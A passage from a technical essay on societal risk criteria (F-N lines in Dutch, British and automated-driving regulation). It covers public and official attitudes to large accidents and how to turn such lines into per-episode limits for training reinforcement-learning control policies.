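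With β = 0.03, k = 3 and N_A = 1,000, the numerator 100β is 3 and the denominator is 94.9. Their ratio is 0.0316, and its square is 0.001, the constant in the Dutch line.

Leaving out the expected deaths does little harm over the range where the Dutch line applies. If all thousand sites lie on the line, the standard deviation term is 3 and the expected deaths are 1/n. At ten deaths the total is 3.1, which is 3 per cent over the national limit. At one death it would be 4, a third over it.

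The other simplification, that each site has only one possible accident size, causes a larger error, because a real site can have accidents of many sizes. Suppose every site followed the line at all sizes from one to 1,000 deaths. Each would then contribute 13.3C to the variance, by the sum in the previous section, and the national standard deviation would be about 3.65 deaths. Three times that, plus 1.64 expected deaths, is 12.6, more than four times the limit of 3. All thousand sites could therefore comply with the line while the country broke the rule that is supposed to justify the line.

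The choice of β is also somewhat suspect. TU Delft's own table assigns 0.01 to factories and LPG stations, which gives C = 0.00011, a line nine times lower than the real one. Only β = 0.03 gives the published constant. The derivation therefore looks more like a later explanation of the line than its origin, and the dates support this reading. Provincie Zuid-Holland traces the official role of the reference value to a minister's definition of 1993, while TU Delft credits the step from the nation to the single site to a paper from 1998.

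The formula still shows what the height of a line depends on. C is inversely proportional to the number of sites, so the thousand sites together have a national line of 1/n², which allows ten or more deaths in one accident once in a hundred years. If the number of sites doubles, each site's line should fall by half, but existing permits don't change automatically. For the roughly 100 areas that Dutch dikes protect from flooding, with β = 0.1, TU Delft gets C = 0.11, more than a hundred times the constant for chemical sites. The formula also requires the sites to fail independently, which they wouldn't if they all ran copies of one learned policy.

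### Reference values and hard limits

A constrained Markov decision process rules out any policy that exceeds a limit, however slightly, but neither the Dutch nor the British line is that strict.

Under the minister's 1993 definition, the Dutch line was a value for authorities to weigh when deciding whether a development was acceptable, never a hard legal norm. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, moved policy further from the line. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, an evaluation had found that the F-N curve didn't fit the way administrators and citizens think about risk. The national government therefore introduced "attention areas" around hazardous activities, inside which a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The planned boundary was the reach of the worst incident with a frequency above one in a billion years.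 Authorities must still take group risk into account, but the main question is now where many people might die rather than how often.

South Holland chose to keep the line for its own permits, arguing that a province with so many people and so much industry needs a measurable reference. Its policy rule, which took effect on the same day as the Act, describes what happens when a site's calculated curve exceeds the line:

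1. The province considers a second calculation, which leaves out the employees of certain neighbouring hazardous businesses.
2. If the risk is still too high, a third calculation includes extra safety measures and uses the design with the lowest group risk.
3. If the curve still exceeds the line, the provincial executive decides whether the development is acceptable anyway.

The province doesn't require the operator to reduce the group risk to the line if the operator uses the best available techniques. It aims at least to keep the group risk from increasing. TU Delft notes that an authority also has to give reasons for accepting a risk below the line.

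Local practice may be becoming more rigid. Den Breejen reports that a growing number of municipalities are writing policies under the new Act to assess the absolute height of the group risk, whereas assessments used to measure the change a plan would cause. The municipalities use the result to decide whether new buildings need extra protection against fire or explosions.

Britain's criterion has the firmer wording, since it calls a higher frequency "intolerable". Yet HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and gives the example of emergency services, who may have to enter the intolerable region briefly to save lives. In guidance on chemical sites, since withdrawn, HSE added that it did not force operators to reduce purely societal risks. HSE says in its account of how it regulates that it still relies on the framework's principles. In June 2025 it was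 moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change those principles.

Spouge and Skjong suggested that the International Maritime Organization could treat its F-N criteria for shipping as guidelines that encourage reducing catastrophe risks, rather than as rigid rules. They added that the confusion from this change might outweigh its benefits.

Making one of these lines a hard limit on a policy therefore uses it for a purpose the regulator did not set. This can make the policy too cautious, because training will reject a policy that is slightly over the line at one accident size even if it is much safer at every other size. An authority could approve the same policy.

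Encoding the line as a limit can make a learned policy less safe. British operators whose risk is tolerable must still reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable, that is, until the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An algorithm that maximises reward subject to the line is not required to reduce risk any further. If running the plant faster earns more and causes more accidents, the algorithm will increase the speed until it reaches one of the limits.

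A designer can restore part of this duty by charging for the deaths that remain under the line:

maximise (expected reward − w × expected deaths), subject to F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n

Here the reward is in money and w is the price of one expected death. HSE's withdrawn guidance can be used to set w. It valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and multiplied this by a "proportion factor" that rises from 1 towards a suggested maximum of 10 as the risk approaches the intolerable region. That puts w between £1.65 million and £16.5 million. With this term in the objective, the policy slows the plant down whenever doing so costs less than w per expected death prevented, even when the risk is far below every limit.

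The Dutch treatment of sites that are already over the line has a counterpart too. If the existing installation has the curve F₀(n), the limit on a new policy can be

F(n) ≤ the larger of C(n) and F₀(n)

The new policy may then carry over an existing breach but may not make it worse. This is somewhat stricter than South Holland's aim because it applies separately at every accident size, whereas an authority may accept an overall improvement.

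No formula can replace an official who hears reasons and makes an exception. One way to leave room for exceptions is to train several policies under lines of different heights, say C, 2C and 5C, and show the authority what each higher line makes possible. The authority has little reason to depart from the line at C if the policy trained at 2C produces hardly any more, but it may have a good reason if no policy trained at C can keep a hospital supplied with oxygen.

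### Thresholds for general-purpose AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, apply the same idea to the most advanced general-purpose models. They discuss risk thresholds made up of several pairs of likelihood and severity, each corresponding to a point on a criterion line, and illustrate them with an F-N diagram. They consider risk thresholds more principled than the more common capability thresholds, which describe what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. But because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they recommend basing decisions on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds mainly to help set them.

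California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophic risk. This threshold is close to the number of deaths in Britain's criterion, although it also includes serious injuries. The Act gives no yearly frequency, so it sets the horizontal position of an anchor point but not its height. HSE has had both coordinates for chemical sites since 2001 but has not applied them to AI. It says it is still developing its regulatory approach to AI with other regulators and government departments.

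A frequency limit would also need a defined scope. The Canvey Island figure applies to a group of installations with a known population around them, while a general-purpose model can run in many places at once. A limit of one such incident in 5,000 years would be about a thousand times stricter if it applied to a whole industry of a thousand deployments than if it applied to each deployment separately.

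## Whether society wants a slope steeper than minus one

The slope of a criterion line determines how much a death counts when other people die in the same accident. On the line C/n^α, frequency times n^α is the same at every point. A regulator who finds all points on the line equally tolerable therefore treats an accident with n deaths as n^α times as bad as an accident with one. Dividing by n gives the weight of each death, n^(α−1). With a slope of minus one, this weight is always 1. In an accident that kills 100 people, each death counts ten times as much as a death that occurs alone if the slope is minus 1.5, and 100 times as much if it is minus two.

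Høj converts these weights into money, starting from 7 million Swiss francs per death. A hundred deaths in separate accidents cost 700 million francs. With a slope of minus two, one accident with 100 deaths costs 70 billion, so something other than the deaths has to account for the remaining 69.3 billion. For 1,000 deaths, that remainder is almost 7 trillion francs, and Høj points out that the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. With a slope of minus 1.5, the same formula leaves a remainder of 6.3 billion at 100 deaths and 214 billion at 1,000.

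Three claims could support a steeper slope. The first is that people find a single accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each. The second is that large accidents do damage beyond the deaths, for example by ruining a town's economy. The third is that regulators should act on that preference or damage. Surveys can test only the first claim.

### What the public prefers

After a fire killed 31 people at King's Cross station in 1987, London Underground paid for research on how much its passengers valued safety. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that passengers' concern about control and responsibility justified spending more to save a life on the Underground than on the roads, but that the possibility of large accidents did not.

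*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports how 222 people responded in 1994 to the statement that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent agreed and 67 per cent disagreed. They then chose between two ways of spending the same money, each of which would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Forty-six per cent preferred preventing small accidents, 23 per cent preferred preventing large ones, and the rest thought the two equally good.

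The researchers also asked those who preferred one scheme how many small accidents would have to be prevented for the two to be equally good. On average, respondents valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later revised this to 0.79, because averaging ratios can mislead. If half a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the average ratio is 1.25 whether one divides A by B or B by A. Part of the result may also reflect respondents' doubts that spending would prevent large accidents, which they said have unique and unpredictable causes.

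Opinions changed very little after a real disaster. In 1998, only 20 per cent of 130 people thought that the possibility of large accidents justified giving rail safety priority over road safety. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash killed 31 people near London, the share was 23 per cent in a follow-up survey of 150 people. The second group included more regular rail users, so the two surveys are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) concluded from them that people's trade-offs between hazards differed much less than the values built into public policy.

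The largest of the British surveys did find a small premium for preventing deaths in large accidents. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) combined 1,033 home interviews with 1,957 online responses. Respondents valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-death accident, and for a large tunnel fire the ratio was 1.11. Each safety programme in the survey would prevent ten deaths. If all ten occurred in one accident, a slope of minus two would require a ratio of 10, and a slope of minus 1.5 a ratio of 3.2. The ratio of 1.18 corresponds to a slope of only minus 1.07.

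Other researchers have estimated the exponent directly. Rheinberger and Treich report a 2010 experiment in which Rheinberger asked people to choose between road safety policies with different accident frequencies and death tolls. He estimated an exponent of 0.84, which would make an accident with 100 deaths count as much as about 48 single deaths. The 100-death figure is a long extrapolation, because the experiment involved between one and six deaths a year. In two studies that used hypothetical gambles with up to 1,000 deaths, most participants' answers also implied exponents below 1.

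Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results of this kind. Thirteen are evidence against aversion to large accidents, three support it and three are mixed. The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some of the experiments hardly tested the question. In one by Keller and Sarin, 53 people decided how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 per cent chance of dying, while full doses for half the islanders would give that half a 5 per cent chance and the others 15 per cent. All but one of the 53 chose equal doses. The review counts this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, too close for anyone to notice. Fairness is a better explanation, because the participants' choices matched almost perfectly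 what they considered fair.

Wording also has a large effect on people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. When they described the outcomes as deaths, 78 per cent of people chose the gamble, compared with 28 per cent when they described the same outcomes as lives saved. Olivola and Sagara shifted people's answers by showing them different distributions of death tolls beforehand.

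People also leaned towards risky options in the experiments in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, which concern rescues from fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. But a rescue differs from a regulator's decision about whether to allow a plant, because the people in a rescue are already in danger and a gamble may offer the only chance of saving them all.

The evidence for aversion comes from more unusual cases. Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether one person should die for certain to save 99 others, or whether all 100 should each face an independent 1 per cent chance of death. One hundred chose the certain death, but in a later replication 42 of 53 preferred the gamble. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, but their respondents focused on the size of the accident and paid little attention to its probability,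 so they may not have weighed the two against each other.

### Officials, engineers and accident records

Officials worry more about large accidents than the public does. Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, questioned 23 decision-makers in the Lyon area and found them strongly averse to catastrophes. The sample was small but included most of the people who made such decisions there. The researchers asked what probability of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident with ten deaths. For 100 deaths, someone who counts every death equally would answer one in a hundred, while someone whose preferences match a slope of minus two would answer one in a thousand.

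Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, put the same question to Swedish citizens and to public administrators, and asked both to answer as policy-makers. The most common answer among the 453 citizens was to prevent many small accidents. Of the 194 administrators, who worked in fire and rescue services, about 40 per cent chose each side and 20 per cent were indifferent. One possible reason for the difference is that officials expect to take the blame for a disaster. Rheinberger's participants, however, held the planner accountable for repeated small accidents and regarded rare large ones as chance.

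British railway policy first followed the experts and then the public. In 1994, British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million where an accident could affect many people who had little control, and at £715,330 elsewhere. The ratio of 2.8 came from expert judgement about six factors, including dread, blame and the potential for catastrophe. The industry's safety body dropped the higher value in 2003. Even so, according to Jones-Lee and Spackman, the railway regulator seems to accept a rule of thumb that still gives large accidents some extra weight. When the risk to each individual is low, the rule allows a measure to cost one to two times its benefit if there is no risk of wider social consequences, and three times if there is some.

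The rarity of large accidents doesn't by itself show that society wants a steep slope. Large accidents are often rare because several safeguards have to fail at once, and this would be true even if nobody cared about their size. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers argued that society's acceptance of everyday hazards and its concern about possible disasters showed an aversion to catastrophe. Their argument relied on the idea that the relationship between the size and frequency of past accidents reflects what society will tolerate, so accident records seemed to support a steep slope. Records and preferences differ on the Underground, where about half of deaths over time can be expected to come from accidents that kill ten or more, yet passengers gave those deaths no extra weight.

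### Damage beyond the deaths

A large accident could deserve extra weight even if people value every death equally. Ralph Keeney's *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980) proposes a model that values the direct, personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) gives economic damage and lost jobs as examples of indirect effects. It warns that risk analyses often neglect these effects, although they can be the most important part of the risk.

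The number of deaths is a poor guide to this damage. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the death toll alone can represent the social impact of an accident, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. A leak that kills one person may signal more future trouble than a bus crash that kills thirty if the leak reveals a fault in fifty other plants. Similarly, O'Donnell reports that research for HSE found little evidence that society is averse to multiple deaths as such, but some evidence that dread, blame and what an accident reveals about future dangers all matter.

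Some deaths even do less indirect damage when they happen together. Rheinberger and Treich cite an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft is defective. If they take separate planes, one of them certainly dies and three are bereaved. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all four die, leaving nobody in the family to grieve. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately so that one accident cannot kill the country's two most senior leaders.

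A common argument for a steep slope is that large accidents overwhelm hospitals, but this can lead to double counting. If patients die because the burns unit is full, a good risk analysis already includes them in N, so a steeper slope would count the same shortage again. Other consequences of overloaded services begin when demand exceeds capacity, so they don't grow as a smooth power of the death toll. An extra limit at the corresponding accident size would represent them better than a steeper slope. More generally, Høj recommends modelling indirect consequences explicitly. In a training problem, the designer could subtract the estimated harm from the reward and leave the slope at minus one.

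### Whether regulators should act on it

Cass Sunstein argues for giving extra weight to the very largest death tolls. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths in the United States with the certainty of 200 deaths. Expected deaths are 200 in both cases, but he argues that losing two-thirds of the population would be far worse than a million separate losses of 200 people. This is hard to dispute, but it gives little reason to add extra weight for chemical plants, where an accident might kill a hundred people and leave the country's institutions intact.

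At that scale, giving extra weight to large accidents can lead to more deaths overall. A regulator who applies the weights behind a slope of minus two would rather prevent one expected death in hundred-death accidents than 99 in single-death accidents. If there is money for only one of these, that choice results in 98 more expected deaths. O'Donnell reports that the balance of opinion in HSE's research was against putting such weights into numerical estimates of risk, though there was some support for considering large accidents elsewhere in the decision.

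Aversion to large accidents can also conflict with fairness. In the serum experiment, for example, sharing the risk equally made the number of deaths slightly more variable. Keeney proved in 1980 that this conflict is general when people's risks are independent, so a regulator who wants both to equalise individual risks and to avoid large death tolls has to compromise on one of these aims.

Public opinion doesn't settle whether the slope should be steeper than minus one. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each further death as the total rises, which could explain an exponent below 1 on the number of deaths. Few regulators would value the hundredth victim less than the first for that reason. But a regulator who dismisses this insensitivity as a bias can't easily cite public fear of disasters as a reason to give deaths in large accidents more weight. A slope of minus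 one counts each death equally, so it requires neither adjustment.

### Dutch factories and Dutch floods

Dutch policy, as Jongejan pointed out, gives large death tolls extra weight at industrial sites but not in floods. Differences in cost could explain part of this. He argues that societal risk criteria are about efficiency and should ideally differ between activities when the marginal cost of reducing risk does. A short derivation shows how this could affect the slope. Suppose that halving an accident's frequency always costs the same, however rare the accident already is. Holding the frequency at f then costs a·ln(f₀/f) a year, where f₀ is the frequency without precautions and a measures how expensive prevention is. If each death is valued at v and the accident kills n people, the yearly total is

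a·ln(f₀/f) + v·n·f

This is lowest at f = a/(v·n). If a is the same for accidents of every size, the best frequencies have a slope of minus one. If prevention is ten times cheaper for accidents that are ten times larger, the slope is minus two, although every death still has the same value. Differences in prevention cost could therefore reconcile the two Dutch policies. But the published derivation of the industrial line starts from a limit on the standard deviation of deaths and doesn't include prevention costs.

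Jongejan also gives a reason to value flood prevention more highly than the flood analyses do. Those analyses implicitly assume that people can insure themselves fully at a fair price. But large floods are hard to insure, partly because the losses are so concentrated, and without full insurance, bearing a risk typically costs more than the expected loss. This argument doesn't imply a slope of minus two, however.

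### Showing three slopes side by side

Among the slopes in common use, minus one is closest to the public's stated preference. The two estimates above that can be converted to an exponent are 0.84 and 1.07. A slope of minus two is a policy choice, with some support from officials such as those in Lyon. None of these studies estimated an exponent of 1.5, so a designer who uses it is choosing a compromise.

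A designer can train one policy under each slope and show an authority the results, but the lines have to be comparable. If all three lines have the same value at one death, the steeper ones are stricter at every larger size, and their policies may look safer only because their limits are tighter. One solution is to adjust the lines' heights so that each allows the same maximum expected deaths a year. With at most 1,000 deaths in one accident, that maximum is 7.49C for a slope of minus one, 2.55C for minus 1.5 and 1.64C for minus two. In the table, all three lines allow a maximum of 0.075 expected deaths a year, the figure for the British line.

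| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Slope −1.5 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| 10 or more | 0.0010 | 0.00093 | 0.00046 |
| 100 or more | 0.00010 | 0.000029 | 0.0000046 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.000010 | 0.00000093 | 0.000000046 |

A line with a slope of minus two now allows fatal accidents 4.6 times as often as a line with a slope of minus one, but allows accidents with 1,000 or more deaths only 1/220 as often. The steeper line is stricter for accidents with five or more deaths.

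For each policy, the authority should see the plant's output, the expected deaths and the F-N curve. Expected deaths will usually differ between the policies, because a policy rarely reaches its limit at every accident size. If the policy trained at minus two causes more deaths in total, the authority can see how many additional deaths in small accidents it would accept to make large accidents rarer. If the three policies have nearly the same output and F-N curves, the choice of slope makes little difference at that plant.

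## From a line to a short list of limits

Whatever slope an authority chooses, a designer has to turn the line into a short list of numbers that a training program can compare with what happens in simulated episodes. This means deciding what counts as one accident, converting yearly frequencies into frequencies per episode, and picking the accident sizes at which to check the line.

### What counts as one accident

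An F-N curve counts accidents one at a time, while reinforcement learning usually adds up cost over an episode. Suppose a plant has an accident that kills exactly five people about once a century, and never a larger one. Its F(10) is zero. But if the designer applies the limit to total deaths per year, two such accidents in one year count as one accident with ten deaths. This has a probability of about 0.00005 a year, five times what the Dutch line allows at ten deaths. The error grows with episode length. For the same plant, the probability of two or more accidents in a ten-year episode is 0.0047, or 0.00047 per year of operation.

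The opposite mistake is to count every time step separately. A toxic cloud might kill four people in one simulated minute, five in the next and three in the one after. A cost computed minute by minute records three small accidents, so F(10) misses an accident with twelve deaths.

The simulator therefore needs a rule for grouping deaths into accidents. One workable rule is to count all deaths from an initial failure, and from anything it sets off, as one accident. The simulator labels each initial failure, passes the label on to whatever that failure triggers, and keeps a running death toll for each label. When a toll first reaches a level n_k, the simulator adds 1 to the counter for that level. With levels at 10, 20, 40 and 80, an accident that kills 50 people adds 1 to each of the first three counters. The average of each counter over many one-year episodes gives F(n_k).

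The running death tolls have to be part of the state, because costs in a constrained Markov decision process may depend only on the current state and action. The simulator also has to simulate each accident to its end, even after the episode ends, or it will leave out the later deaths.

Grouping accidents by cause becomes difficult when the shared cause is the policy itself. If a software update makes a thousand cars misread the same road sign, all the resulting crashes would be one very large accident under this grouping, whereas they would be counted separately in road statistics. The designer should use the counting convention behind the criterion line, since the line's height only makes sense for accidents counted that way.

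*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The definition of F(n) has no such exemption, so a designer who adopts the exemption has to check that the line was meant only for accidents the system itself causes.

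### From years to trips

If an operation makes M trips a year and each episode is one trip, the limit per trip is C(n)/M. With a million trips a year, a yearly limit of 10⁻⁷ becomes 10⁻¹³ per trip. If the number of trips doubles, the limit per trip halves, even though the policy is the same.

Unlike a yearly limit, a limit per hour of driving doesn't cap the total for the whole operation, but it is convenient for comparing a system with human drivers. One example from Werling and colleagues has a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for severe or fatal injuries. At this rate, a car that drives 300 hours a year would cause one such injury about every 22,000 years. A hundred thousand such cars would cause 4.5 a year, even though each car meets the limit. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), a preview of a conference talk, announces a reference for acceptable risk that aims at effectively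 no incidents in a fleet.

A limit per trip is also an average over all trips. A policy could comply even if all its accidents happened on the 1 per cent of trips that run in fog, where its accident rate could be 100 times the limit. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, treat compliance mainly as a fleet-wide matter, but note that designers can add limits for specific situations.

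Many training methods work with probabilities instead of frequencies. The probability of at least one accident is never higher than the expected number of accidents, so a cap on the frequency also caps the probability. Using a cap on the probability to limit the frequency is safe only if accidents are rare and seldom come in clusters.

When accidents come in clusters, the probability of at least one accident can be much lower than the expected number of accidents, even if accidents are rare. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a faulty sensor causes ten large accidents before anyone notices. The yearly probability of at least one accident is 0.0001, but the expected frequency is 0.001 per year, so applying the frequency limit to the probability would be ten times too lenient. If every trip ends at its first accident, the expected number of accidents per trip equals the probability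 of an accident on that trip.

### Choosing the levels

Let the levels be n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_K, with the limit F(n_k) ≤ C(n_k) at each. No limit applies between levels, but F(n) can't rise as n grows, so it is at most C(n_k) between n_k and n_{k+1}. If n_{k+1} is r times n_k, the line falls to almost C(n_k)/r^α just before n_{k+1}. A policy can therefore meet every limit and still exceed the line by a factor of up to r^α.

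The three points that define the Dutch line, at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, show how large this error can be. A policy whose only accidents kill 99 people and happen once in 100,000 years has an F(10) of 10⁻⁵, exactly the limit, and an F(100) of zero. But the line 10⁻³/n² allows only about 10⁻⁷ at 99 deaths, so the policy's frequency there is about 98 times the limit.

| Ratio r between levels | Levels needed from 10 to 1,000 | Largest excess at slope −1 | Largest excess at slope −2 |
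|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 3.16 | 5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.26 | 21 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Setting the limit at n_k to C(n_{k+1}) removes the excess, because F(n) then stays at or below C(n_{k+1}) throughout the gap, and the line doesn't drop below that value before the next level. However, the limit at n_k is now r^α times stricter than the line. With levels at 10, 100 and 1,000 and α = 2, a plant would have to make accidents with ten or more deaths a hundred times rarer than the regulator requires.

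A designer can also use the line's value at the geometric mean of the two levels, √(n_k·n_{k+1}), which splits the error between being too lenient and too strict. If each level is double the previous one and the line has a slope of minus two, the policy can exceed the line by at most a factor of two, and the limit is at most twice as strict as the line.

Adding levels reduces both errors, but each new level requires estimating the frequency of more rare accidents and adds another limit to balance during training. If a system can produce only a few accident sizes, the levels are better placed at those sizes. The invented chemical plant has accidents with 1, 3, 10, 40 and 200 deaths, so five limits at those sizes reproduce the line exactly. This works only while every policy produces the same five sizes. If a policy moves dangerous operations to rush hour, the toxic cloud that crosses the road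 may kill 70 people instead of 40.

### The top of the list

Above the top level, the limit stays at C(n_K), while a line without a cut-off keeps falling. With a top level of 1,000 and a slope of minus two, accidents with 5,000 deaths can be 25 times as frequent as the line allows, and those with 10,000 deaths 100 times as frequent. As with any line that levels off, the maximum expected number of deaths depends on how large an accident can be.

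The designer therefore needs to know the size of the largest possible accident, N_max, and can set the last limit to C(N_max). This number has to come from physical facts, such as how many passengers a train holds or how much chlorine a site stores. Simulated episodes can't establish it, because a larger accident may not have occurred in them yet.

Suppose a driverless metro runs a million trips a year, no accident on it could kill more than 1,000 people, and the authority borrows the Dutch F-N line for the whole operation. If the fatality levels start at ten and double each time, the list has seven limits, from 10 deaths to 640.

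| Deaths | Line, per year | Cautious limit, per year | Cautious limit, per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 or more | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 or more | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 80 or more | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 160 or more | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 320 or more | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
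| 640 or more | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Each cautious limit is the line's value at the next higher level, and the last is its value at 1,000 deaths. If a policy meets all seven limits, its F-N curve lies under the line at every size from 10 to 1,000 deaths. Accidents with fewer than 10 deaths still need separate limits.

### The Quantitative Risk Norm

Engineers of automated cars have come closest to this procedure. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, requires them to list hazards and estimate how often a car encounters the situations in which each hazard could cause harm. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that this doesn't suit a self-driving car, because the number of possible situations is practically infinite and how often the car encounters them depends on the speed and distance it chooses.

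Their alternative starts by dividing outcomes by severity into *consequence classes*. Each class has a strict budget, the highest frequency at which such outcomes may occur. Their example has three classes for injuries and three for lesser events, such as forcing someone else to brake hard. They don't propose actual frequencies, because how safe an automated car must be is still an open question.

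They then sort every conceivable incident into exactly one *incident type*. In their example, one type is a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at less than 10 km/h. They assume, using made-up figures for illustration, that 70 per cent of these collisions cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones. Collisions at 10 to 70 km/h are a separate type and can also kill. Passing within a metre of someone at more than 10 km/h is a third type and counts towards the lesser classes.

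For each class, the contributions from all incident types must add up to less than the budget. Suppose the budget for light injuries is 8 per million hours and faster collisions already cause 2. If the designer allows 10 slow collisions per million hours, these add 7 light injuries, for a total of 9. To meet the budget, slow collisions have to fall below 8.6 per million hours, which also reduces the moderate injuries they cause from 3 to less than 2.6.

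The same arithmetic can turn a criterion line into limits on events that are easier to count. Suppose that 10 per cent of a plant's toxic gas releases kill ten or more people and 1 per cent kill a hundred or more. If releases happen f times a year, the Dutch line requires 0.1f ≤ 10⁻⁵ and 0.01f ≤ 10⁻⁷. The second limit is stricter, so f can be at most 10⁻⁵. Releases are a hundred times as common as accidents that kill a hundred or more people. But the percentages depend on how the plant operates, and a policy that releases gas when the wind blows towards the town will change them.

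A policy can also stay within a budget in ways nobody would accept. Warg and colleagues give the example of assigning all the permitted deaths to collisions with children, because these are harder to avoid. An F-N line doesn't prevent this either, since N is only the number of people killed.

### Class budgets and cumulative limits

A class budget limits only the incidents in that class, whereas F(n) also counts all larger accidents. To guarantee that class budgets satisfy a criterion line, a designer can give the class from n_k up to the next level a budget of C(n_k) − C(n_{k+1}), and the top class a budget of C(n_K). The budgets for the class starting at n_k and all higher classes then add up to C(n_k).

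These budgets are stricter than the limits they replace. With a slope of minus one and levels that double, the class from 10 to 19 deaths gets only half of C(10). A policy whose accidents never kill more than 19 people is therefore allowed only half as many accidents with ten or more deaths as the line permits. If every class gets the full C(n_k) instead, F(10) can reach C(10) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), almost twice the limit. With a slope of minus two and levels a factor of ten apart, the first method is too strict and the second too lenient by only about 1 per cent.

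Class budgets can penalise an improvement. If a car learns to brake earlier, some fatal collisions become collisions with light injuries, and the extra light injuries may push that class over its budget. With cumulative limits, making an accident less severe can never cause a breach.

BMW's framework uses three cumulative severity levels: light injuries or worse, severe injuries or worse, and deaths. In an example, human drivers cause 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The cumulative rates are therefore 9 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the automated system must stay below each rate by a chosen safety factor. Werling and colleagues justify the cumulative form mathematically. The probability of a light injury or worse always rises with impact speed, while the probability of only a light injury eventually falls because severe injuries become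 more likely.

Both frameworks grade injuries by severity, but neither sets separate limits for the number of people killed in one crash. Warg and colleagues tentatively treat a crash with more than two parties as the sum of several one-to-one incidents. A car that kills five pedestrians at once would then use as much of the fatality budget as five separate fatal crashes. Such a budget limits expected deaths but can't reflect aversion to large accidents. Encoding a societal line would require adding levels for the number of deaths in a single crash.

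### From the norm to driving decisions

To use such a norm on the road, engineers convert it into a probability per dangerous encounter. Werling and colleagues multiply the frequency of a situation by the probabilities that the system reacts wrongly, that a collision follows and that someone is hurt. Suppose another car cuts in once every 100 hours, one wrong reaction in ten leads to a collision, and one collision in ten injures someone. A limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour then allows a wrong reaction in one of every thousand cut-ins.

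*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives a norm for collisions with pedestrians and assumes that a car encounters a pedestrian on an urban road with a 70 km/h speed limit once every 10,000 hours. The highest permitted probability of impact per encounter is those 10,000 hours divided by the required time between impacts.

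| Impact speed | Required average time between impacts | Highest probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 10% |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1% |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours | 0.1% |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours | 0.01% |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 0.001% |

In 2021, Rodrigues de Campos, Kianfar and Brännström used ratios like these to set a car's speed, an approach they call *precautionary safety*. In an example that Krook and colleagues recount, a car travelling at 60 km/h on this road has a 5 per cent chance per encounter of hitting the pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h. Such impacts would happen once every 200,000 hours on average, five times as often as the norm allows, so the car must slow down. To drive at 70 km/h, it would have to brake well enough to reduce that chance to 1 per cent.

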